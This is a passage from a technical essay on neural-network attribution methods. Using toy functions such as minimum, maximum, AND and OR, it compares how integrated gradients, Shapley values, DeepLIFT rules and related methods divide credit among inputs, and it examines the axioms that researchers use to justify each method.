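| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Integrated gradients averages the slopes over the points $(\alpha, 0.5\alpha)$. For the product, the average slopes are 0.25 and 0.5, and multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 0.5 gives equal credits. The ReLU unit is off until $\alpha = 2/3$, so each average slope is $1/3$, and the larger input gets twice as much credit. For the minimum, $x_2$ is the smaller input all along the line, so it gets all the credit.

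Even the input that receives more credit differs among the three functions. Integrated gradients gives more credit to $x_1$ for the ReLU unit, more to $x_2$ for the minimum, and equal credit to both for the product. The logic is the same in all three cases, so the encoding must determine how integrated gradients divides the credit. A researcher who knows only that part of a network computes AND cannot predict the division.

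Integrated gradients also gives different attributions for different versions of OR. At $(1, 0.5)$, the functions $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ all equal 1, but their attributions are $(0.75, 0.25)$, $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(1, 0)$, respectively.

The arithmetic of integrated gradients is correct here, because the three versions of AND differ along the line: at $(0.5, 0.25)$, the product is 0.125, the ReLU unit gives 0 and the minimum is 0.25. If the inputs are brightness values, a half-bright image is a meaningful input, so the network's response to it should arguably affect the credits. The case for this is much weaker if the inputs are answers to yes/no questions, because the network's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 are then a by-product of how it computes the logic, and the credits depend on inputs that can never occur.

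### Why the product gives equal shares

The product is linear in each input separately: if we hold $x_2$ fixed, $x_1 x_2$ is a straight line in $x_1$. Functions with this property are multilinear. With two inputs, they all have the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a + b x_1 + c x_2 + d x_1 x_2$$

The slope in $x_1$ is $b + d x_2$. It changes at a steady rate along the line from the baseline to the input, so its average is the midpoint between its first and last values. The first value times the change in $x_1$ is the effect of switching $x_1$ before $x_2$, and the last value times that change is the effect of switching $x_1$ after $x_2$. Integrated gradients therefore averages the effect of $x_1$ over the two possible orders, which is the Shapley value.

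The result holds for any number of inputs. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that integrated gradients, which economists call the Aumann-Shapley method, equals the Shapley value for every multilinear function. The equality still holds if the function also contains separate terms for single inputs, such as $x_1^2$.

Their example is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its bill is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill rises from 4 to 90. If the firm multiplies each factor's change by the bill's slope with respect to that factor at the final values, it attributes increases of 18, 82.5 and 30 to the three factors. These total 130.5, but the bill rose by only 86. Their formula for a product of three inputs gives about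 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

A truth table has values only at the corners of a square, where every input is 0 or 1, and any such table extends to exactly one multilinear function. The game theorist Guillermo Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced this construction to help compute the values of large games. If $v$ stands for the entries of the table, the extension for two inputs is

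$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)\,v(0,0) + x_1(1 - x_2)\,v(1,0) + (1 - x_1)x_2\,v(0,1) + x_1 x_2\,v(1,1)$$

For AND, only the last entry is 1, and the formula reduces to $x_1 x_2$. For OR, the last three entries are 1, and it reduces to $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets each input of the extension as the probability that a player takes part in the game. The product $x_1 x_2$ is then the probability that both players take part if they decide independently. By Owen's theorem, as the same paper states it, a player's Shapley value equals the average slope of the extension along the diagonal from all zeros to all ones. Integrated gradients computes the same average when the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones.

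This suggests a way to make integrated gradients independent of the encoding when the inputs are binary. One could keep the network's outputs at the corners, replace everything between them with the multilinear extension, and apply integrated gradients to that. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, consider this option and reject it because the computation doubles with every binary input. Their network for predicting house prices in Bangalore has 36 binary inputs, so a full extension would need $2^{36}$ corners, or about 69 billion. They prefer to let the binary inputs take values between 0 and 1 and use the network's outputs there.

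The way the logic is encoded could then distort the credits, but the practical effect on this network seems to have been modest. Hama and colleagues changed one house's features into another's, one at a time, using each method's credits to choose the order that should raise the predicted price fastest. They scored each order by how far the predicted price exceeded a steady rise. Over 391 houses, an approximation of the Shapley value scored 0.628, integrated gradients 0.572, gradient times input 0.206 and a random order $-0.020$. When the aim was to lower the price quickly, the first two were nearly equal, at 0.423 and 0.422. However, the test checks only the order of the inputs, so two methods can score equally well while dividing the credit very differently. Gradient times input was also at a disadvantage because it ignores the second house.

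Sun and Sundararajan also proved a converse. If integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for every baseline and input, the function must be multilinear, apart from separate terms for single inputs. Agreement at one baseline and input is much easier to get. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, show that on the line from all zeros to all ones, the two methods also agree for products such as $e^{x_1} e^{x_2}$, which apply the same function to each input. They call the joint terms covered by their result "still quite special" because these terms stay the same when the inputs swap places.

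### What integrated gradients repairs

The first failure occurs when the output is flat at the actual input. Gradient times input gives no credit there, while integrated gradients recovers the credit from the earlier part of the line, where the output was still rising. The second failure occurs when a unit has just switched on. The slope jumps from 0 to its full value, but integrated gradients counts it only over the short stretch where the unit is on. The third failure occurs when only one input has a nonzero slope along the entire line, so averaging the slopes still gives the other input no credit.

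More than one of these can occur in the same function. At $(2, 3)$, the function $\min(1, x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 and is flat in both inputs, so gradient times input gives $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$, which fixes the saturation problem because the credits now add up to the output, but $x_2$ still gets nothing. For $\text{ReLU}(\min(x_1, x_2) - 10)$ at $(10.1, 15)$, gradient times input gives $(10.1, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives $(0.1, 0)$, which removes the oversized credit for $x_1$ but still gives $x_2$ nothing.

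The third failure also persists when a network combines many minima and maxima. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, a work of 2024 on training with logical rules, calls a function single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero slope, and proves that any combination of single-passing functions is single-passing too. Take "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and ($x_3$ or $x_4$)", built as

$$\min\big(\max(x_1, x_2), \max(x_3, x_4)\big)$$

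At $(0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7)$ the output is 0.7, the value of $x_4$. Multiplying every input by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number too, so with a zero baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients both assign all 0.7 to $x_4$ and nothing to the other three inputs. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output to 0.2.

In a trained network, a missing credit is not enough to identify its cause. In the 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In their example, gradient times input misses GATA, which could be due to saturation or to something like a minimum. Integrated gradients can help distinguish the two, because it would restore the credit if the cause were saturation. If it also gave zero, ablation could show whether the network needed the pattern, because setting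 the larger input of a minimum to 0 brings the output down to 0. The smaller input of a maximum is harder to detect, because at $(1, 3)$ both gradient methods give it zero and ablating it does not change the output.

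## What the axioms say about crediting only the smaller input

The Shapley value gives some credit to the smaller input of a maximum. At $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, if $x_1$ switches first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ then raises it from 1 to 3. If $x_2$ switches first, it raises the maximum from 0 to 3, and $x_1$ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a credit of $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$ and $x_2$ a credit of $(2 + 3)/2 = 2.5$.

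For the minimum, the input that switches first adds nothing, because the other input is still 0. In the bicycle workshop, likewise, a frame or wheels alone make no bicycle. The input that switches second adds the whole output of 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5.

Integrated gradients gives $(1, 0)$ for the same minimum. Researchers have tried to choose between such answers using axioms, properties that a good attribution method should have.

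### Two verdicts on the same example

Shrikumar and colleagues argue against the one-sided result using the network $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ the two effects of $x_1$ cancel, and $x_2$ gets all the credit for lowering the ReLU's output from 3 to 2. But $x_2$ can only do this if $x_1$ has turned the ReLU on. If $x_1$ were 0, the ReLU would be off for any positive $x_2$, and $x_2$ would contribute nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues call these credits misleading because they leave out this dependence.

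Sundararajan and colleagues object to the Shapley value on practical grounds and don't claim that $(1, 0)$ is the better answer for the minimum. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and going through them in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients usually needs at most a few hundred gradient calculations. The Shapley value also uses images that mix original pixels with black ones, which may be unlike anything the network saw in training. Neither objection matters much for a function of two numbers.

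Two years later, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) considered the minimum at $(5, 1)$ and again found neither answer obviously superior. They give the Shapley values as 2.5 and $-1.5$, reasoning that the larger input raises the minimum and the smaller one lowers it. But by their own definition, an absent input takes its baseline value, here 0, so each input gets 0.5. Their numbers would be correct if an absent input were dropped from the minimum. Then 5 alone would give 5, and adding 1 would lower the output by 4.

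### Axioms that both answers satisfy

Linearity requires the credits for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of the credits for each function. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for an input that the function doesn't depend on.

Both methods satisfy all five wherever integrated gradients is defined. (DeepLIFT, by contrast, violates implementation invariance.)

The dummy axiom doesn't support Shrikumar and colleagues, even though the minimum depends on both inputs. It only specifies when an input must get zero credit, and no axiom on the list requires credit for every input that the function depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues do require that a feature get some credit if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output differs too. This requirement doesn't apply at $(1, 3)$, where both features differ from the baseline. A general requirement would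 go too far, because an input that still has its baseline value should get no credit, however much the function depends on it.

Symmetry doesn't rule out $(1, 0)$ either. The two inputs of a minimum are interchangeable, but the axiom applies only when their values are also equal, and here they are 1 and 3. A reasonable further requirement is that swapping the values swaps the credits. Integrated gradients meets that requirement too, since it gives $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(3, 1)$.

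### Other paths from the baseline

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. A path method can follow any continuous, piecewise smooth path $\gamma(t)$ between them. At each step it multiplies the slope in an input by that input's change, and it adds up the results:

$$\text{credit}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big) \, \frac{d\gamma_i}{dt} \, dt$$

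For the minimum, if neither input decreases along the path, each input gets credit for how much it increases while it is the smaller of the two. The table shows the credits at $(1, 3)$ for four paths.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Credits for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|
| Straight line | (1, 0) |
| Through (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Through (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Through (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) |

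By moving the two corners of the last path, one can produce any split between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing, the economic study of how to divide a joint project's cost among its participants. As they state it, path methods are the only ones that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. So these four axioms don't limit how a method splits the minimum's credit between its two inputs.

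They add that an average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfies the axioms. For two inputs, the Shapley value uses the paths through $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$. These give attributions of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ respectively, which average to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

The theorem needed correcting when applied to neural networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) reports that Lundstrom and colleagues found counterexamples in 2022, and it restates the corrected version. This version adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may get negative credit if the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. For analytic functions (a subset of smooth functions), the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are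 exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any input. This rules out a credit of $-1.5$ for an input of a minimum, but both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ remain possible.

### How the straight line became the special one

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded in 2017 that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Take the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, so with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the credit of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the credit of $x_2$ is the rest of the unit square. A path that stays below the diagonal gives $x_1$ less than half the credit. This breaks symmetry because the inputs have equal values and interchangeable roles. If a path crosses the diagonal, the imbalances on the two sides could cancel for the product. The proof therefore uses a function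 that varies like a product only on one stretch where the path is off the diagonal, and is constant before and after that stretch.

Lerma and Lucas showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. Symmetry restricts the path only when two inputs have equal values at both ends. So a method could use the straight line in those cases and bent paths in all others, including the path to $(1, 3)$ that splits the minimum's credit equally. Requiring the credits to swap when the values swap doesn't exclude such methods either. The 2023 preprint of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's paper gives a counterexample that bends the path for one baseline and input, mirrors the bend when the values are swapped, and uses straight lines otherwise.

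Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires credits to stay the same when an input's units or zero point change, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the workshop counts its wheels in batches of three pairs, the input $(1, 3)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. A path method with this property must therefore reach $(1, 3)$ by a stretched copy of its path to $(1, 1)$. Symmetry makes the path to $(1, 1)$ straight, so the path to $(1, 3)$ is straight too, and the credits for the minimum are $(1, 0)$.

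The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. The theorem excludes it only because it averages over several paths instead of using one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer a single path because it takes the least computation, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a straight line is the simplest path. These are good reasons for choosing a method to run on large networks, but they don't show that the larger input of a minimum deserves no credit.

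### Characterisations that don't assume a path

Other results in the 2025 paper single out integrated gradients without assuming a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires credits to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, where the output is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. If the inputs are dollars in a common fund, the proportional split seems fairer.

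A minimum doesn't depend only on the sum of its inputs, so proportionality doesn't apply to it directly. But linearity and affine scale invariance extend its reach, since many other functions are combinations of such sums. The product, for example, is

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\right]$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, wherever integrated gradients is defined, it is the only method that satisfies these three axioms together with completeness and non-decreasing positivity. They concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. It would be odd to reject equal credit for a minimum because of an intuition about money in a common fund.

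Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's results concerns products of powers, such as $x_1^{100} x_2$, which equals $2^{101}$ at $(2, 2)$. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the product is zero if either is missing. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of $100/101$, which matches its share of the factors, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this more equitable. So equal shares are not obviously right for every function that needs both inputs.

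Functions with kinks need separate treatment in all of these results. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow networks built from ReLU units, maxima and smooth layers, but exclude cases such as ties, where integrated gradients is undefined. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it uses only the outputs at the four corners.

They also show that the credits don't depend on the kinks being perfectly sharp. The smooth function $\ln(1 + e^{az})/a$ approaches ReLU as $a$ grows. When it replaces every ReLU unit, integrated gradients of the smoothed network approaches that of the original, provided the original network's slopes exist at almost every point of the line. For the minimum at $(1, 3)$, the smoothed version of $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives credits of about $(0.965, 0.104)$ for $a = 10$ and $(0.997, 0.010)$ for $a = 100$, and the larger input's credit approaches zero as $a$ grows.

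### Demand monotonicity

One axiom, demand monotonicity, does count against integrated gradients on the minimum itself. Sundararajan and Najmi define it to mean that if a function never decreases when input $i$ increases, then raising input $i$ while the other inputs stay fixed must not lower that input's credit. The name comes from cost sharing, where each input is the amount a participant demands. A participant who could lower her bill by demanding more would have a reason to exaggerate her demand.

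Suppose the workshop with one frame and three pairs of wheels buys three more frames. The input goes from $(1, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$, and the workshop can now assemble three bicycles instead of one. Under integrated gradients, the frames' credit falls from 1 to 0, while under the Shapley value it rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The jump in credit at $x_1 = x_2$ therefore violates demand monotonicity as well as continuity.

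The Shapley value satisfies the axiom because it averages $x_1$'s contributions in the two orders, $f(x_1, 0) - f(0, 0)$ and $f(x_1, x_2) - f(0, x_2)$, and raising $x_1$ can't lower either difference if $f$ never decreases in $x_1$. With integrated gradients, raising $x_1$ moves the entire line, and the slope of $f$ in $x_1$ may be smaller along the new line.

The failure doesn't require a kink. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, discusses the function $x_1 x_2/(x_1 + x_2)$, which is smooth for positive inputs. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of

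$$\frac{x_1 x_2^2}{(x_1 + x_2)^2}$$

With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.5 to 0.75, but the credit for $x_1$ drops from 0.25 to about 0.19. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is always half the output.

Economists studied this conflict long before integrated gradients existed. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a 1995 working paper published in a journal in 1999, Friedman and Moulin considered methods that satisfy the dummy axiom and are additive in the cost function. Among these, the methods that average over orders of the participants are exactly those that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. The Aumann-Shapley method (integrated gradients) follows from scale invariance and a form of proportionality. No method in this class satisfies both demand monotonicity and that form of proportionality.

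Sundararajan and Najmi applied these results to attribution. In their version, the Shapley value and integrated gradients share the axioms of linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance and symmetry. Adding demand monotonicity yields the Shapley value, while adding proportionality yields integrated gradients. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the 2022 paper criticised applying the results this way because networks differ from cost functions in ways that affect the proofs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's own theorem on proportionality repairs the integrated gradients result.

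Demand monotonicity alone doesn't require equal credit. A method that always switches $x_1$ first satisfies it and gives $(0, 1)$ for the minimum at $(1, 3)$. Adding symmetry gives both orders the same weight, which makes the shares equal.

Chen also doubts that demand monotonicity is always necessary. The axiom concerns the change from one input to another, whereas an attribution explains the whole change from the baseline. To find out what caused the change between two inputs, we can use the earlier one as the baseline. From $(1, 3)$ to $(4, 3)$ only the number of frames changes, so integrated gradients credits the frames with both additional bicycles. However, a reader who compares two attributions from the same zero baseline will still see the frames' credit fall.

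The Shapley value violates a different kind of monotonicity. Chen uses a model of the risk of default,

$$\min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2, \; 0.3)$$

where $x_1$ counts payments more than two months late and $x_2$ counts payments one to two months late. One more payment of the first type never raises the risk by less than one of the second, so it should arguably get at least as much credit per payment. At $(6, 1)$ the risk is 0.3, and the Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.05. That is about 0.042 for each very late payment and 0.05 for the milder one, so the order is reversed. Integrated gradients gives about 0.046 and 0.023 per payment, and Chen proves that it always preserves the order on average in this sense. *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing* (2004) adds that neither method satisfies group monotonicity, a related axiom for groups of participants.

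Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, and suggest using the axioms particular to each method to decide when to use it. For the minimum, demand monotonicity seems the most relevant axiom, because integrated gradients noticeably violates it there. But it is hard to call that a decisive error when the Shapley value reverses the order of two inputs in a model almost as simple.

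### Two questions about the same output

The two answers for the minimum make more sense as answers to different questions. The first question is which input would raise the output if it were increased slightly. At $(1, 3)$ only $x_1$ would, so a workshop owner deciding what to buy next should buy frames. The second is which input's removal would reduce the output to zero. Removing either one would, so an owner worried about theft should lock up both frames and wheels.

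The table compares the direct answers with the attributions at $(1, 3)$, using a zero baseline.

| | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in each input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Fall in output when one input is removed | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Rise in output when one input is added to the baseline | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |

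For two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the second and third rows. For the minimum, it credits both inputs because removing either one eliminates the output, but each gets only half of that effect, as completeness requires. For the maximum, it credits $x_1$ even though neither raising $x_1$ slightly nor removing it would change the output. That credit comes entirely from the output $x_1$ would produce alone.

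Integrated gradients identifies the input to raise in both columns, but only because the slopes are constant along the line from $(0, 0)$. With the baseline $(0.5, 0)$, it gives most of the credit for the minimum to the larger input, as shown earlier.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value. If the class of possible models is rich enough, a user who sees only the attributions can't in general do better than random guessing at whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. An input with zero credit can still affect the output. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measured result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find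 out and then running the model on changed inputs. For the removal question about the minimum at $(1, 3)$, that means evaluating it at $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 0)$.

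## Methods that credit both inputs, and what equal shares leave out

The Shapley value gives each input of a minimum half the credit, but on a large network it takes far more computation than a gradient method. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to get a similar result from a single backward pass through the network, and one of its two rules also splits the credit for a minimum equally.

### DeepLIFT's two rules

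DeepLIFT works with changes from the baseline instead of slopes. It compares each unit's value at the actual input with its value at the baseline, and divides the difference among the unit's own inputs. This is easy for a weighted sum, where each input contributes its weight times its change. DeepLIFT's rules differ in how they pass these contributions through a ReLU.

The Rescale rule multiplies every contribution to a ReLU's input by the same ratio, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. For $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the contributions to the ReLU's input are $+3$ from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 1 and the contributions stay at $3$ and $-1$. The network then subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, which leaves $x_1$ with a credit of $3 - 3 = 0$ and $x_2$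 with $0 - (-1) = 1$, the same credits that integrated gradients gives.

The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and the negative contributions as two players and gives each its Shapley value. If $+3$ comes first, it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. If it comes after $-1$, it raises the total from $-1$ to 2 and the output from 0 to 2. The credit for $+3$ is the average:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(3) - \text{ReLU}(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(2) - \text{ReLU}(-1)\big] = 2.5$$

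The credit for $-1$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(-1) - \text{ReLU}(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(2) - \text{ReLU}(3)\big] = -0.5$$

After the subtraction, $x_1$ has $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $x_2$ has $0.5$. At $(1, 3)$ the rule also gives 0.5 each.

### What the equal split depends on

RevealCancel splits the credit equally here because the two inputs contribute to the ReLU with opposite signs. In $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which also encodes AND, both contributions are positive, so the rule puts the inputs in the same group and divides the group's credit in proportion to their contributions. At $(1, 0.5)$ the credits are $(0.33, 0.17)$, the same as for integrated gradients, while the Shapley value gives 0.25 each.

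RevealCancel can also credit inputs to a unit that never switches on. Suppose a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z - 2)$, and $z$ receives contributions of $+3$ and $-2$ from a baseline of 0. Since $z$ only reaches 1, the unit is off at both the baseline and the actual input, and Rescale gives no credit. RevealCancel gives $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, because $+3$ alone would have switched the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale if values below the threshold are noise. In their DNA network, they got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the early layers, which probably detect short patterns, and RevealCancel only in a later one. The user therefore has to decide which cancelled contributions are meaningful.

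With three inputs, RevealCancel's shares depend on how the network computes the minimum. Suppose it first computes $m = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and then $\min(m, x_3)$. RevealCancel gives half the credit to $m$ and half to $x_3$, then splits $m$'s half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/3. If the network computes $\min(x_1, \min(x_2, x_3))$ instead, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and the other two inputs get 1/4 each.

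A smaller change can make the result even stranger. With $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the network can leave out $m$ and compute

$$x_1 - h - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - h - x_3)$$

which is still the minimum of all three. At $(2, 1, 3)$ the last ReLU receives $+2$ from $x_1$, $-1$ from $h$ and $-3$ from $x_3$. RevealCancel gives the positive group a credit of 1 and the negative group $-1$, which $h$ and $x_3$ share in the ratio 1 to 3. Following these credits back to the inputs gives $(-0.125, 0.375, 0.75)$. The first input now has negative credit, although raising it can never lower a minimum.

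These results violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show the same for DeepLIFT with two networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks output 0. At $(3, 1)$ both output 1. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from $-1$ to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so Rescale halves the contributions of $3$ and $-1$ to give $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the 1 is subtracted inside the inner ReLU, so the contributions are $2$ and $-1$, and Rescale leaves them unchanged. Integrated gradients and RevealCancel both give $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both networks, so RevealCancel passes this test even though it fails on the nested minima.

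Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could end at either of two such networks, depending on its random starting point. In the nested minimum, $x_3$ enters at a later step than the other two inputs. It is hard to see why that should double its share, even if one could argue that a method that looks inside a network should reflect what happens there.

Max pooling causes a similar problem in practice. If a network computes a maximum as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, RevealCancel gives $(0.5, 2.5)$ at $(1, 3)$, which is also the Shapley value. If the network uses a built-in maximum, there is no ReLU to apply RevealCancel to. The gradient gives all the credit to the larger input in that case, and Shrikumar and colleagues list how to improve on it as an open question.

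### Contributions that cancel

At $(3, 1)$, cancellation hides one input of the minimum. It can also hide both inputs of a unit. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a toy model of heart attack risk. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the patient has chest pain, and $x_2$ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. The model computes $\text{ReLU}(0.9x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the total is $-0.1$, so the output is 0. The unit is off along the whole line from the baseline, so gradient times input and integrated gradients both give $(0, 0)$. But without the second symptom, the output would be 0.9.

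RevealCancel gives $(0.45, -0.45)$. Dejl and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because they measure a conflict by how much of one input's effect the other reverses, which here is 0.9. Their method, CAFE, gives each input separate positive and negative scores. The user sets a constant between 0 and 1 that controls how much the cancelled effects count. With the constant set to 1, CAFE gives $x_1$ a positive score of 0.9 and $x_2$ a negative score of 0.9.

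Separate scores are also informative for the minimum. At $(3, 1)$, the highest setting gives $x_1$ a positive score of 3 and a negative score of 3, and $x_2$ a positive score of 1. A reader can see that $x_1$ affects the output in two ways that cancel. Subtracting the negative scores from the positive ones gives $(0, 1)$, which loses this information. At $(1, 3)$, $x_1$ has a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and $x_2$ has a positive score of 1, so the combined scores are again $(0, 1)$. The larger input now gets all the credit, so combining the scores still credits only one input.

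Dejl and colleagues estimate that 49 percent of the units in their simple feedforward networks and 30 percent in their transformers take part in conflicts. They counted the units that were off despite having nonzero inputs. This measure is loose because it includes units whose inputs all push them down, which have no conflict, and leaves out units that are on but have inputs pushing in both directions.

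### Changing the baseline, the path or the function

Integrated gradients can give both inputs of a minimum some credit if we change the baseline, the path or the function. The table shows the results for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$.

| Version | Credits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Straight line from (2, 0) | (-0.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| Average of these two baselines | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 |
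| From (0, 0) through (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Smoothed minimum, $t = 0.1$ | (0.97, 0.10) | 1.07 |
| Smoothed minimum, $t = 1$ | (0.72, 0.85) | 1.57 |

With the baseline $(2, 0)$, the point at $\alpha$ is $(2 - \alpha, 3\alpha)$. $x_2$ is smaller on the first half of the line and $x_1$ on the second half, so the average slope for each input is $1/2$. The inputs change by $-1$ and $3$, so their credits are $-0.5$ and $1.5$. The credit for $x_1$ is negative because $x_1$ was still falling while it was the smaller input.

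*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains why one might average over many baselines. A baseline of zeros may not stand for "nothing present" at all. For example, a blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but a patient with that level would get no credit for it, because the value equals the baseline. In the same way, a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws baselines $x'$ from a distribution, such as the training data, and averages over both the baseline and the position on the line:

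$$\text{(expected gradients)}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x', \alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The credits now add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. Suppose the four baselines $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 4)$ are equally likely. The credits for the minimum at $(1, 3)$ are then 0.125 and 0.375, which total 0.5, the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. The critical input gets less credit than the other, partly because its value of 1 equals its average over the baselines.

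Averaging over a continuous distribution of baselines also removes the jump in credit at $x_1 = x_2$, since a baseline with two equal values then has probability zero. But an accurate result takes more samples, and the user must choose a distribution instead of a single baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether this merely postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. For the minimum, the choice of distribution largely determines how credit is split between the inputs.

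Changing the path helps less, because if the inputs move from zero one at a time, the last to move gets all the credit. A fixed order therefore only changes which input gets no credit.

Smoothing replaces the minimum with a function that has no kink:

$$-t \log\left(e^{-x_1/t} + e^{-x_2/t}\right)$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn get the same function by smoothing the ReLU in $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with $t = 1/a$. A larger $t$ makes the kink more rounded. At $t = 0.1$ the total exceeds 1 because the smoothed function is about $-0.07$ at the baseline instead of 0.

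At $t = 1$ the larger input gets more credit than the smaller one. As $t$ grows further, the function approaches the average of the two inputs minus a constant, and the credits approach those of the average, $(0.5, 1.5)$. The two inputs get equal credit at $t \approx 0.82$, but no property of the minimum is a reason to choose that value. At $t = 1$ the function also approximates the minimum poorly, since it outputs 0.31 at $(1, 1)$, where the minimum is 1. Strong smoothing gives both inputs credit because it changes the function being explained.

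### The same shares for AND, OR and the average

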